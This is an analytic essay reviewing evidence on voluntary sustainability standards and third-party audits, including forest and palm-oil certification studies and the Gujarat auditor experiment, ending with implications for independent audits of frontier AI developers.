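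Evans went further in an interview with the *Guardian*, saying that the bodies had become "captured and dominated by corporations", according to *Clinic-incubated org documents systemic failure of business and human rights tool*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The 2017 seat counts do not establish this, although companies could still dominate through money, expertise and stamina, as MSI Integrity argues they do.

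### The replies

The best-known defence, Bennett Freeman's *Time to Bury MSIs? Not So Fast*, appeared on the website of Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It gives Freeman's view rather than the clinic's, whose students and staff had worked on *Not Fit-for-Purpose*. Freeman, a former US State Department official, had led the process that produced the Voluntary Principles and co-founded the Global Network Initiative, which deals with government demands on internet companies. He had also sat on the early boards of the other two bodies he defended.

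Freeman argued that the founders meant these bodies to supplement governments, and only as a first step. The Fair Labor Association's *Statement on the Not Fit-For-Purpose report* makes the same point. The association, which works on labour conditions in clothing supply chains, accused the report of starting from "a faulty premise", that such bodies permanently replace regulation. But MSI Integrity had said that they should not replace it. The dispute is over whether governments treat them as a replacement anyway. A mention in a national plan is weak evidence of that. Evans gave a stronger example, a proposed European law that would limit the liability of companies following recognised industry standards. If a law gives a voluntary standard that role, people are exposed to its weaknesses even if its founders meant it only as a supplement.

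Judy Gearhart of the Accountability Research Center took a position between the two. In *Rethinking MSIs*, also on the clinic's site, she accepted the idea of these bodies as a stopgap but called most of them weak stopgaps.

Freeman also claimed that his four bodies had "highly developed accountability mechanisms" obliging companies to demonstrate their efforts to the other members. For the Voluntary Principles, this seems to conflict with the 2017 survey, which found no check on members beyond voluntary self-reporting. Freeman faulted that body for inadequate external transparency. Both descriptions could be true if the campaign groups that belong to the body hear more than the public does, but then the public has to trust the participants. He conceded that it was hard to show direct benefits, or "even correlation between commitments and outcomes", for any of the four.

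His objection to sweeping judgements is stronger. MSI Integrity defends such judgements by arguing that all 40 bodies share the same basic parts: a mixed board, a standard and some form of assurance. But the Global Compact has no outside evaluation, while the Fair Wear Foundation, a clothing body, publishes a report on each member's progress against each of its standards, so an average over the two describes neither accurately. ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards bodies, makes a similar complaint in its *Response to MSI Integrity report*, though it welcomed the research and agreed that standards cannot replace public regulation.

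ISEAL also pointed to a website hosting more than 700 studies of sustainability standards and similar market-based schemes, though that total does not show how many had a sound comparison group. The benefits ISEAL lists include better profits for small farmers and the conservation of tree cover, and it accepts that standards alone can do only so much for human rights. A label could therefore help forests while doing little for the people who work in them, in which case ISEAL and MSI Integrity would both be partly right.

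Academic work on multi-stakeholder bodies is large and scattered. *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability* (2019), by Frank de Bakker, Andreas Rasche and Stefano Ponte, reviews 293 articles and sorts them into three themes: who has a say in creating and governing the bodies, how the bodies become established, and what impact they have. The surveys are weakest on impact, and a body can do well on the first two themes without having much of it.

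Researchers at the University of Warwick tested one part of the third theme by studying what complaints procedures achieve for workers and communities. They found that complainants could win compensation or get their jobs back. The vast majority of those who had used the Fair Labor Association's procedure considered it valuable, although its limitations seriously affected what workers obtained. These findings are broadly consistent with the interviews in the Philippines, Nigeria and Cameroon, because a study of complainants leaves out people who have never heard of a procedure.

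### Which bodies the surveys describe

Both surveys give every body equal weight. The Global Compact, which reported more than 9,000 companies in 2017, counts the same as a small label for cut flowers. So although nine in ten bodies evaluated their members' compliance, most companies in the field belonged to one that only asked them to evaluate themselves.

The samples also reflect MSI Integrity's interest in human rights. Most of the bodies cover farms, forests, mines and consumer goods, and neither survey found one specific to health care or finance, where product safety and systemic risk matter more. The 2020 sample contains a single technology body, the Global Network Initiative. MSI Integrity acknowledges that affected people are harder to identify for such a body, since almost anyone may use the internet, and suggests concentrating on those most exposed, such as users living under repressive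 governments. A standard for frontier AI developers would have the same difficulty, so counting the seats for affected communities may be a poor way to judge how well its board represents the public.

The researchers chose the features on their checklist, such as sanctions and complaints procedures, because they considered them important to a body's effectiveness. They did not examine whether bodies with these features changed companies' conduct more than bodies without them.

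## Comparisons of certified or signatory firms with others

A body's rules show what it could do to a firm that broke them, but not whether joining changes how firms behave. To estimate that, researchers compare members with similar non-members, because they cannot observe what the members would have done had they not joined.

### Separating the certificate from the firms that hold it

Firms that already behave well can join without changing much, which distorts a simple comparison of members with non-members. Suppose certified forests lose 0.5 per cent of their trees a year and uncertified forests lose 1.5 per cent. If the certified forests were already losing only 0.5 per cent before they joined, certification changed nothing, but the comparison would suggest that it cut losses by two thirds. This problem, called selection, can also make a useful programme look worse than it is, when firms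 with bad records join to deflect criticism.

Members can differ greatly from outsiders. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) covers 3,010 forest properties in Mexico, 64 of which held an FSC certificate at some point. The certified properties averaged about 19,200 hectares and the others about 3,200. Communities, rather than private owners or the state, held 94 per cent of the certified properties but only 39 per cent of the rest. Certified forests also had fewer people living nearby and were farther from cities, and remote forests tend to lose fewer trees regardless of who manages them. The early promoters of FSC in Mexico had deliberately started with forests that were already well run.

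To make fair comparisons, the three economists estimated each property's probability of certification, called a propensity score, from traits such as its size, terrain, travel time to the nearest city and potential farming income. They did this separately in four regions, then matched each certified property with the four uncertified ones in its region that had the closest scores. They dropped every property without a match, which left 205 of the original 3,010.

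Matching can only balance what researchers can measure, and no database records whether a forest manager is conscientious. Many studies therefore also compare changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

The subtraction removes fixed differences between the groups, such as a good manager who was there all along, and anything that affects both groups equally, such as a fall in timber prices. It cannot remove a change that affects only members at about the time they join. If a new manager applies for a certificate and also stops illegal clearing, the certificate's estimated effect will include the manager's work. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths if nobody had joined, so researchers check whether the groups did so in earlier years.

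Palm oil in Indonesia shows how much the second half of the formula matters. From about 2011, large companies pledged to stop producing or buying palm oil grown on newly cleared land. These were promises by individual companies rather than rules of a multi-stakeholder body, but judging them poses the same problem. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector achieve high compliance* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) compared 328 plantations linked by ownership to a company with a pledge and 164 linked to companies without one.

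| Plantations | Forest lost per year, 2001–2012 | Forest lost per year, 2018–2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner had a pledge | 7.1% | 0.5% | −6.6 |
| Owner had no pledge | 7.1% | 0.6% | −6.5 |

Clearing had almost stopped on the plantations of companies with a pledge, as those companies could truthfully report, but it had also almost stopped on other plantations. Only about 3 per cent of the plantations owned by companies with a pledge still lost more than 1 per cent a year. The pledges' estimated effect was a reduction of 0.12 percentage points a year, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. Stigler and colleagues attribute the general decline to economic and policy conditions that made clearing harder and less profitable. They also found no significant effect when they linked plantations to pledges through sales instead of ownership, but that result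 is weaker because clearing trends already differed between the two groups before the pledges.

The distinction between compliance and additionality (change beyond what would have happened anyway) applies to every body in this field. A high pass rate at audit may mean that a standard changed its members' behaviour, or that it required only what they were already going to do.

### Forest clearing in Mexico and Indonesia

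Blackman and colleagues used satellite images to measure the share of each property that lost its trees every year from 2001 to 2012. In their matched sample, the average was about 0.11 per cent a year. They estimated that certification raised this rate by 0.03 of a percentage point, with a standard error of the same size, so the effect is indistinguishable from zero. They also found no significant effect when they looked only at selectively logged forests, at northern and southern Mexico separately, or at each year before and after certification. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), the version published in an economics journal, reported the same null result.

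Mexico's certified forests were losing so few trees that FSC had little loss to prevent. A 30 per cent cut in clearing would have lowered the annual rate by about 0.03 of a percentage point, which is no more than the standard error. By the usual rule of thumb, the study would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if certification had cut clearing by roughly three quarters. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large reduction in clearing, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

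The satellite measure also records cleared land but not the gradual thinning of standing forest, and Blackman and colleagues think FSC's main environmental benefit might be in reducing that thinning. The measure covers the whole property, although some certificates apply only to part of it. Measuring the whole property dilutes any benefit inside the certified part, but it also shows when owners protect that part and clear the rest.

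Audit records suggest another explanation. When auditors find a shortcoming, they send the forest manager a corrective action request that lists what must change. In earlier work, Blackman and two co-authors read more than 1,000 of these requests to 35 Mexican properties and found that most concerned minor procedures, and that they dealt more with social, economic and legal matters than with the condition of the forest. Newsom and Hewitt examined requests to 129 properties in 21 countries and concluded that most required real changes on the ground. They wrote for the Rainforest Alliance, which ran the SmartWood certification programme they were assessing. The requests show only what auditors asked for, and the forest might have changed without them.

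Blackman and colleagues also noticed a pattern too weak to count as a finding. Clearing on certified properties seemed to rise in the fourth year after certification and drop sharply in the fifth, just before the renewal audit. They suggest that some managers may clear forest before the audit. If so, an inspector who arrives on a known date would visit when little clearing is under way.

Other researchers had mostly reached similar conclusions. Blackman and colleagues found six earlier studies that tried to control for selection. Five of them, on Sweden, Peru, Cameroon, Honduras and Brazil, found little or no environmental benefit from certification. Studies that did not control for selection were generally more favourable, as one would expect if better-managed forests are certified first.

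Indonesia was the exception. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015), in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, studied Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where FSC had certified four logging concessions by 2008. They matched 67 villages that overlapped those concessions with 33 of 832 villages in uncertified concessions, using some of the 33 several times. They matched the villages on 15 traits, including poverty, slope, and distance to mills and ports. They estimate that certification reduced forest loss by about 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008. They also found more small gaps in the forest, which selective logging leaves behind, and no significant change in the number of forest fires.

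The estimate of 5 points has a standard error of 2.9, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a slight harm to a benefit of more than 10 points. The calculation also treats the 67 villages as independent, although four concession holders made the decisions that affected them all, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The way Miteva and colleagues measured change is another problem. They subtracted each village's forest loss in 2006–2008, after certification, from its loss in 2000–2006, and compared the result across the two groups. The earlier period is three times as long. Suppose a certified village steadily loses 2 points of forest cover a year and its matched village loses 1. The formula gives 12 − 4 = 8 for the certified village and 6 − 2 = 4 for the other, so certification appears to have a benefit of 4 points although nothing changed. This false benefit arises only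 if the certified villages were losing forest faster before certification. Matching should have reduced such differences, but the method does not rule them out, and the possible error is about as large as the reported effect.

The social results were more striking. Compared with matched villages, certified villages shifted away from firewood, and their leaders reported fewer cases of air pollution and respiratory illness. Miteva and colleagues found no sign that sick and poor people had moved out, but they could not show from their data how a logging certificate would produce cleaner air within about two years. Fire counts did not fall significantly, so they offer no explanation.

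### Wildlife in Gabon and the Republic of Congo

The most favourable evidence for FSC comes from *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paired each of seven certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with the nearest uncertified concession that had similar terrain and forest. Between 2018 and 2021 they set up 474 automatic cameras on a regular grid, ran them at the same time in both concessions of each pair, and collected nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species.

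Cameras in certified concessions recorded 1.5 times as many mammals per day as cameras in uncertified ones. They recorded mammals over 100 kilograms 2.7 times as often, those of 30 to 100 kilograms 2.5 times as often, and those of 10 to 30 kilograms 3.5 times as often. There was no difference for mammals under 10 kilograms. Forest elephants appeared 2.5 times as often in certified concessions. The rates for large mammals there were similar to published figures from protected areas in the region.

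Hunting probably explains the pattern. Logging roads open remote forest to hunters, who prefer large animals, and these breed too slowly to recover quickly. FSC requires companies to close old roads, forbid their vehicles to carry wild meat, offer workers other sources of meat and pay for patrols. The field teams, searching on foot, also found fewer snares, cartridges and hunting camps in certified concessions.

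Zwerts and colleagues had no photographs from before certification. A company that already patrolled its forest, and applied for a certificate because it could pass easily, would produce the same pictures. The seven certified concessions belonged to only five companies, so the habits of a few managements could account for much of the gap. One further certified company refused to let the researchers in, which may have removed an unflattering case. The results were consistent across all seven pairs, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out selection. The study shows convincingly that certified companies in this region run forests with more large animals, but not how much the certificate contributed.

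Protecting wildlife can harm people who hunt for food, such as the BaYaka, a foraging people in the Republic of Congo. *Intergroup Cooperation in Shotgun Hunting Among BaYaka Foragers and Yambe Farmers* cites Doremus's finding that BaYaka living inside FSC-certified areas reported eating less meat than those outside and were more likely to have been ill recently. The likely reason is the limits on subsistence hunting, although FSC's rules protect customary rights to hunt unprotected species. A comparison that counts only elephants would miss these harms.

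### Certified palm oil

The forestry results can be checked against those for palm oil, which the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) certifies. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) used satellite records from 2001 onwards to compare certified and uncertified plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometres. Certification cut deforestation by about 30 per cent compared with similar uncertified plantations, according to UC Santa Barbara, where one of the lead authors worked. Certification had no detectable effect on fires or on the clearing of forest on peat, a carbon-rich soil.

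Companies far outnumbered other groups on the RSPO's board in the 2017 survey, yet RSPO certification seems to have saved some forest. A lopsided board therefore doesn't rule out a standard that changes behaviour, though it may help explain why the standard stopped short of what campaigners wanted. Mongabay's *RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017) reports Kimberly Carlson's comment that the standard as written was insufficient for companies that had promised to end deforestation. The RSPO added strict zero-deforestation criteria in late 2018.

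A 30 per cent cut in deforestation on certified plantations is a much smaller cut overall. Carlson and colleagues found that companies mostly certified older plantations with little forest left. If certified plantations held a twentieth of the remaining forest, for example, and it was cleared 30 per cent more slowly than the rest, total clearing would fall by about 1.5 per cent. Certifying older plantations also let companies get the label where it constrained them least. Stigler and colleagues, summarising later work, add that some clearing moved to land outside Indonesia's official forest zone, which offset the reductions.

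### The Global Compact and the charge of bluewashing

The UN Global Compact has no audits or specific requirements, so it is the natural test of what membership alone can do. Critics accuse its members of "bluewashing", or using the good name of the United Nations, whose flag is blue, without changing what they do. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bayer and the UN Global Compact* reports that campaigners called the chemical company Bayer's use of the Compact a classic case. Georg Kell, then head of the Compact, replied that the practice had become dangerous for companies (Deen 2010, *Bluewashing Has Become a Very Risky Business*). That danger depends on outsiders noticing a gap between promise and conduct, because the Compact does not look for one.

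Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, tested the charge by comparing members' records on human rights and the environment with those of non-members. Members did worse than non-members in areas that were costly to change, and better only in more superficial areas, where a company could take cheap and visible steps. Club theory, of which Prakash is one of the two main authors, predicts this behaviour for a programme without inspections. The split is nonetheless hard to explain by selection alone, because if responsible companies had been more likely to join, members should have looked better in both kinds of area.

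Members' worse performance on the costly items doesn't prove that joining made them worse. Some may have joined because their records were already bad, since companies criticized over human rights have an unusually strong reason to want to be associated with the UN. Either way, customers and governments have little reason to treat membership as a sign of good conduct.

Using records of human rights allegations against companies, Thrall (2021) found that Compact members were more likely than non-members to respond publicly when campaigners accused them of misconduct, a benefit that other measures would miss. He argues that association with the UN lends a company some legitimacy, which makes an open reply less damaging. Replying is much easier than preventing the abuse, so this fits with members taking the easy steps. A reply may still be useful, since it puts claims on record that campaigners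 and journalists can check.

The Compact removes companies for failing to report, so the number of removals measures missed paperwork rather than misconduct. Removals also bias comparisons between current members and non-members, because the companies that remain are on average better organised and more attentive to their public image than the full group that joined. Current members would therefore look better than the original group even if no company had changed. To avoid this bias, researchers need to follow every company that joined, including those later removed.

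Supporters of the Compact can reasonably object that its purpose was to spread norms slowly. Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *The United Nations Global Compact*, describe supporters who expected it to reshape how businesses approach social responsibility, and critics who saw its lack of verifiable obligations as a basic flaw. Comparing members with non-members could understate an effect on business norms, because non-members would absorb the new norms too. Such comparisons cannot test whether the Compact spread norms, which is a weakness in the method but also leaves supporters without evidence for their view.

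### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

Pollution data make it possible to compare members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, with other firms. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association launched the programme in 1989 in response to bad public opinion, according to Lenox (2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

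The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme originally had no outside audits. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether peer pressure in a respected association would gradually pull members up to its standards, or whether, without explicit penalties, some members would benefit from its reputation without doing the work. They compared the toxic emissions of members' plants with those of other chemical producers. They found no sign that the programme had speeded up its members' improvement, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly than non-members. They concluded that opportunism could overcome even strong peer pressure.

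Members' emissions still fell during these years. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. The association could therefore have accurately reported lower emissions every year, but those figures would not have shown whether Responsible Care had any effect, much as with the Indonesian pledges.

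The industry responded that the findings described an outdated programme. Its representative, Yosie, told the same newspaper that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party checks. Nick Basta, writing in the chemical trade press, called the programme's development remarkable because compliance and auditing had become mandatory, even if the programme had begun as a way to head off regulation. According to *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from King's business school, Tuck, a federal government report found that his work with Lenox had a direct role in the reform. King concludes from the wider evidence that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and often use third parties to check them.

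ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, had outside audits from the start. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash compared certified American facilities with others regulated under the same air pollution law, adjusting statistically for facilities' choice of whether to certify. The certified facilities complied better with the law.

Auditing alone may not explain the difference between the two results, because the programmes differed in other ways. Trade associations imposed codes like Responsible Care on their members, many of which had joined for lobbying and other services rather than for the code. Facilities had to volunteer for ISO 14001 and pay for it. Potoski and Prakash therefore had to estimate how much of the better compliance was due to the kind of facility that volunteers, and their correction depends on their model of why facilities join. The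 researchers also measured different outcomes, emissions in one case and regulatory compliance in the other, and a plant can improve on either without improving on the other.

### How much of the difference comes from sanctions

Programmes with outside audits have better results. Four of the five audited cases (Kalimantan, central Africa, palm oil and ISO 14001) show some benefit, while neither programme without audits improved its members' costly behaviour. The club theory predicts this pattern, but the comparison includes only two programmes without audits, and they differ from the audited ones in their industries, their members and the outcomes that researchers measured. Audits and sanctions could account for all of the gap between Responsible Care and ISO 14001 or very little of it, and nobody has the data to estimate their share.

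Some of the variation clearly has other causes. FSC uses the same principles, the same system of accredited auditors and the same threat of losing the certificate everywhere, yet the results run from no detectable effect in Mexico to several times as many large mammals in central Africa. Certifiers may enforce the rules more strictly in some countries than in others, but three other differences are at least as plausible:

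- The starting point differed. Indonesian plantations were losing about 7 per cent of their forest a year before 2012, and Mexico's forests about 0.1 per cent, so the same proportional improvement would be far easier to see in Indonesia.
- The outcomes differed. A company can control hunting by closing roads and paying for patrols, and wildlife responds. Forest clearing also depends on farm prices, land disputes and people who do not work for the company.
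- The methods differed. The study with the largest effects had no data from before certification, while the Mexican study followed the same forests for years and found nothing.

Palm oil gives the clearest evidence on this point, because Carlson and colleagues measured several outcomes on the same plantations. Clearing fell, but fires and the loss of peat forest did not. The auditors, penalties and companies were the same for each outcome, so sanctions cannot explain the difference. The wording of the standard may explain part of it, since enforcement does not prevent harm that a standard permits, and Carlson and colleagues call for strict rules against using any peat.

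Blackman and colleagues tracked forest properties in Mexico whose certificates ended and found no significant change in clearing. This is a small test of the sanction, since clearing might have risen if the threat of losing a certificate had been holding managers back. Most of Mexico's certificates eventually lapsed, but suspensions were rare, and an owner letting a certificate expire is a poor substitute for an auditor withdrawing it for cause.

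The evidence that checks improve compliance is stronger than the evidence that penalties do. ISO 14001's members complied better with the law even though the programme apparently had no penalties, perhaps because many of their breaches had been accidental. The Global Compact's members, by contrast, shirked deliberately, as the theory predicts, taking the cheap steps and avoiding the costly ones. Separating the effects of checks and penalties would require a programme that changed one feature at a time. Responsible Care came close when it added outside checks. A study comparing its members with similar chemical plants before and after that change could show whether the members' emissions began to fall faster.

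## Experiments and audit records on who checks the firms

Comparing members with outsiders could not separate the effect of better checks from that of heavier penalties. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed only the checks. About half of 473 industrial plants received a new kind of audit, and the rest stayed under the old one. The same state regulator supervised both groups, with the same penalties.

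### The old audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Forest companies choose and pay their FSC auditors in much the same way. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor.

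The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their licence over a false report. But hardly anyone checked the audits, and the prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

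### What the experiment changed

The new system had four parts. The first three applied from 2009, and the bonus came in the second year.

1. The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, which had to accept the choice. A plant could no longer look for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit, whatever the auditor reported.
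3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" could happen but not where or when.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

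Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's measurements in both groups. The table gives the results for all pollutants and, separately, for dust from boiler chimneys.

| | Old audits | New audits |
|---|---|---|
| All readings: within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
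| All readings: within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between auditors and back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust: just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust: just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors passed about two thirds of the readings that should have failed, assuming they never failed a compliant one. Under the new system, they passed about one in seven. Old-system auditors falsified dust readings, placing nearly three quarters of them between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a plant looks compliant but not suspiciously clean. The true readings were widely scattered, and 59 per cent exceeded the limit.

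Nine audit firms worked in both groups at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more breaches at the plants under the new system than at the other plants, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

### Why the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, reports a 28 per cent reduction in air and water pollution. However, the measured change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old audits. Capping the highest readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although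 Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the plants' records of past violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the plants furthest above it. The regulator's use of penalties explains why. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where the reading was above ten times the limit. In terms of the inequality p × L ≥ c, the new audits raised p, the chance of detection, for every plant, but L, the loss that follows, was large only for the worst offenders, which were the plants that cut their pollution. This explanation is what the theory predicts, but it remains an inference from the pattern because the experiment did not vary the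 penalties at random.

Duflo and colleagues applied the four changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even if the payment came from a central pool. A higher fee without back-checks would invite auditors to keep the extra money without doing better work. The researchers estimated that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price.

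There is some separate evidence that the bonus mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new audits fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. Nobody randomised the start date, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that back-checks mattered too, because auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at plants still under the old system.

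The regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, and J-PAL reports that software now matches auditors to plants so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They also warned that results might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, attributes the study's influence partly to local conditions: courts that already monitored pollution control, active citizens, and agreement even among industries and auditors that the old system did not work. Without that agreement, firms would have had less reason to give up choosing their auditors.

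### What 16,795 factory audits recorded

Companies that buy clothes, toys and electronics from overseas suppliers also rely on hired auditors to check working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, obtained the records of one of the world's largest firms in this business: 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit listed 6.5 violations, such as blocked exits, excessive hours or underpayment. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory with one another, which removes fixed differences between factories, such as size and industry.

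Auditors found about 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before found 4 per cent fewer. Teams found roughly one more violation for every seven additional in-house courses their best-trained member had taken, but a graduate degree made no detectable difference. Longer-serving auditors found more violations, though the gain shrank with experience. All-female and mixed teams found 5 to 7 per cent more than all-male teams.

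Who paid for the audit made much less difference here than the full package of reforms did in Gujarat, where the share of readings that auditors reported as failing rose from about 17 to 32 per cent. One reason may be that buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so factories that paid still had little control over the process. Buyers may also be content with clean reports, which would make their own auditors lenient too. If either explanation is right, changing only who pays would probably achieve little.

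These records have no equivalent of the back-checks, so when an audit listed fewer violations, the researchers could not directly observe whether the factory had improved or the auditor had looked less hard. According to their interviews, buyers did not decide who paid based on a factory's record, and the audit firm picked its teams mainly by language and availability. That makes it more likely that the payer and the team influenced the audit results, but it is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide.

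The same ambiguity affects repeat audits. A factory's fourth audit listed nearly three fewer violations than its first. Conditions may have improved, but managers also learn what auditors look for, and a returning auditor tends to find fewer violations. Advance notice might also help factories hide problems, although on surprise visits auditors found only 0.2 more violations on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

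### The Ali Enterprises fire

The Pakistani factory fire that MSI Integrity cited shows how a declining list of audit findings can mislead. The factory, Ali Enterprises in Karachi, supplied clothing to the German retailer KiK, which said an independent auditor had inspected it four times "until no fire safety findings were left". KiK's statement, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, dates the last of these audits to December 2011. On 20 August 2012 the Italian certification company RINA certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. The factory burned down on 11 September, killing nearly 300 workers according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) and more than 250 according to later accounts.

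Social Accountability International wrote the standard, and a sister organisation, SAAS, accredited the certifiers. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of labour groups, RINA issued the certificate and a subcontractor carried out the audit. After the fire, Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety. Short and colleagues note that locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of the workers.

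RINA replied that the factory had complied when RINA's auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. This could be true of some of the failings, because somebody can lock a door or remove a fire extinguisher in minutes. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked there for five years, told campaigners that the factory put up extinguishers only on the days auditors came. The barred windows are harder to explain this way, because someone would have had to fit the bars after the audit.

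If Ahmed was right, an honest and well-trained auditor could still have passed the factory on the day of the audit. Having someone else pay the auditor would not have helped, but an unannounced second visit might have. The case also shows that a certifier may lose little after a failure. Survivors and labour groups complained in 2018 to the Italian contact point for the OECD's rules on business conduct. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments for the families and obliged it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

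### Rules that a group chooses for itself

Better auditing addresses deliberate shirking, but Scherer and Palazzo's argument for open debate implies that firms might also shirk less if they had a say in the rules. Nobody has randomly assigned companies to write their own standards. The closest experiments are games that students played for money in university laboratories.

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, in *Institutions and Behavior*, used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. The players could vote on a policy that changed the payoffs to encourage cooperation. Groups that vote for cooperation probably contain more cooperative people, which is the selection problem again, so the researchers randomised whether the votes counted. When the votes did not count, a computer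 decided whether the policy applied. The researchers could then compare players who had voted the same way, some of whom got the policy by vote and others from the computer.

The policy increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it themselves, and Dal Bó and colleagues found that the difference remained after they allowed for who had voted for it. *The Democracy Effect* confirmed the result by applying a new statistical method to the same data. But it found no such effect in another experiment, in which people did a real task and their earnings did not depend on anyone else's effort. A vote for cooperation may therefore work mainly by giving players more reason to expect that the others will cooperate.

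Companies that share a reputation are in a similar position, because each gains more from complying if the others do. But the laboratory differs from a standards body in other ways. The students had to follow the rule they voted on, whereas a company's delegate votes in an assembly and a plant manager has to carry out the decision months later. Companies, unlike the students, can also quit or hire lawyers. Most importantly, the students voted on a ready-made policy, while members of a standards body argue for years over the wording. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that choosing a rule can make people readier to follow it, but almost no evidence on whether argument produces better rules. In a review of such experiments, Dal Bó also reports that people's votes for efficient rules may depend on how well they understand the situation, so firms' information advantage could affect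 votes in a standards body too.

### Carrying the audit results over to AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside checks on the safety and security practices of AI companies, starting from the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat study. It recommends independent auditors but adds that formal independence is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access to the company depends on favourable findings.

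Payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat package to copy. Developers could pay into a pool that someone else administers, at a fee high enough to cover the audits. A pool would not remove every financial tie, since many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies they would audit. An audit firm with few clients also depends heavily on each one, so *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors with other business might find it easier to stay independent.

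Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Few people are qualified to audit AI developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that this shortage may require other safeguards, provided that auditors justify and disclose any departure from best practice. An auditor may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem for financial audits and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. Anyone writing independence rules, including those for California's verification organisations, would have to weigh the benefit of longer assignments against the finding from supply chains that returning auditors find less.

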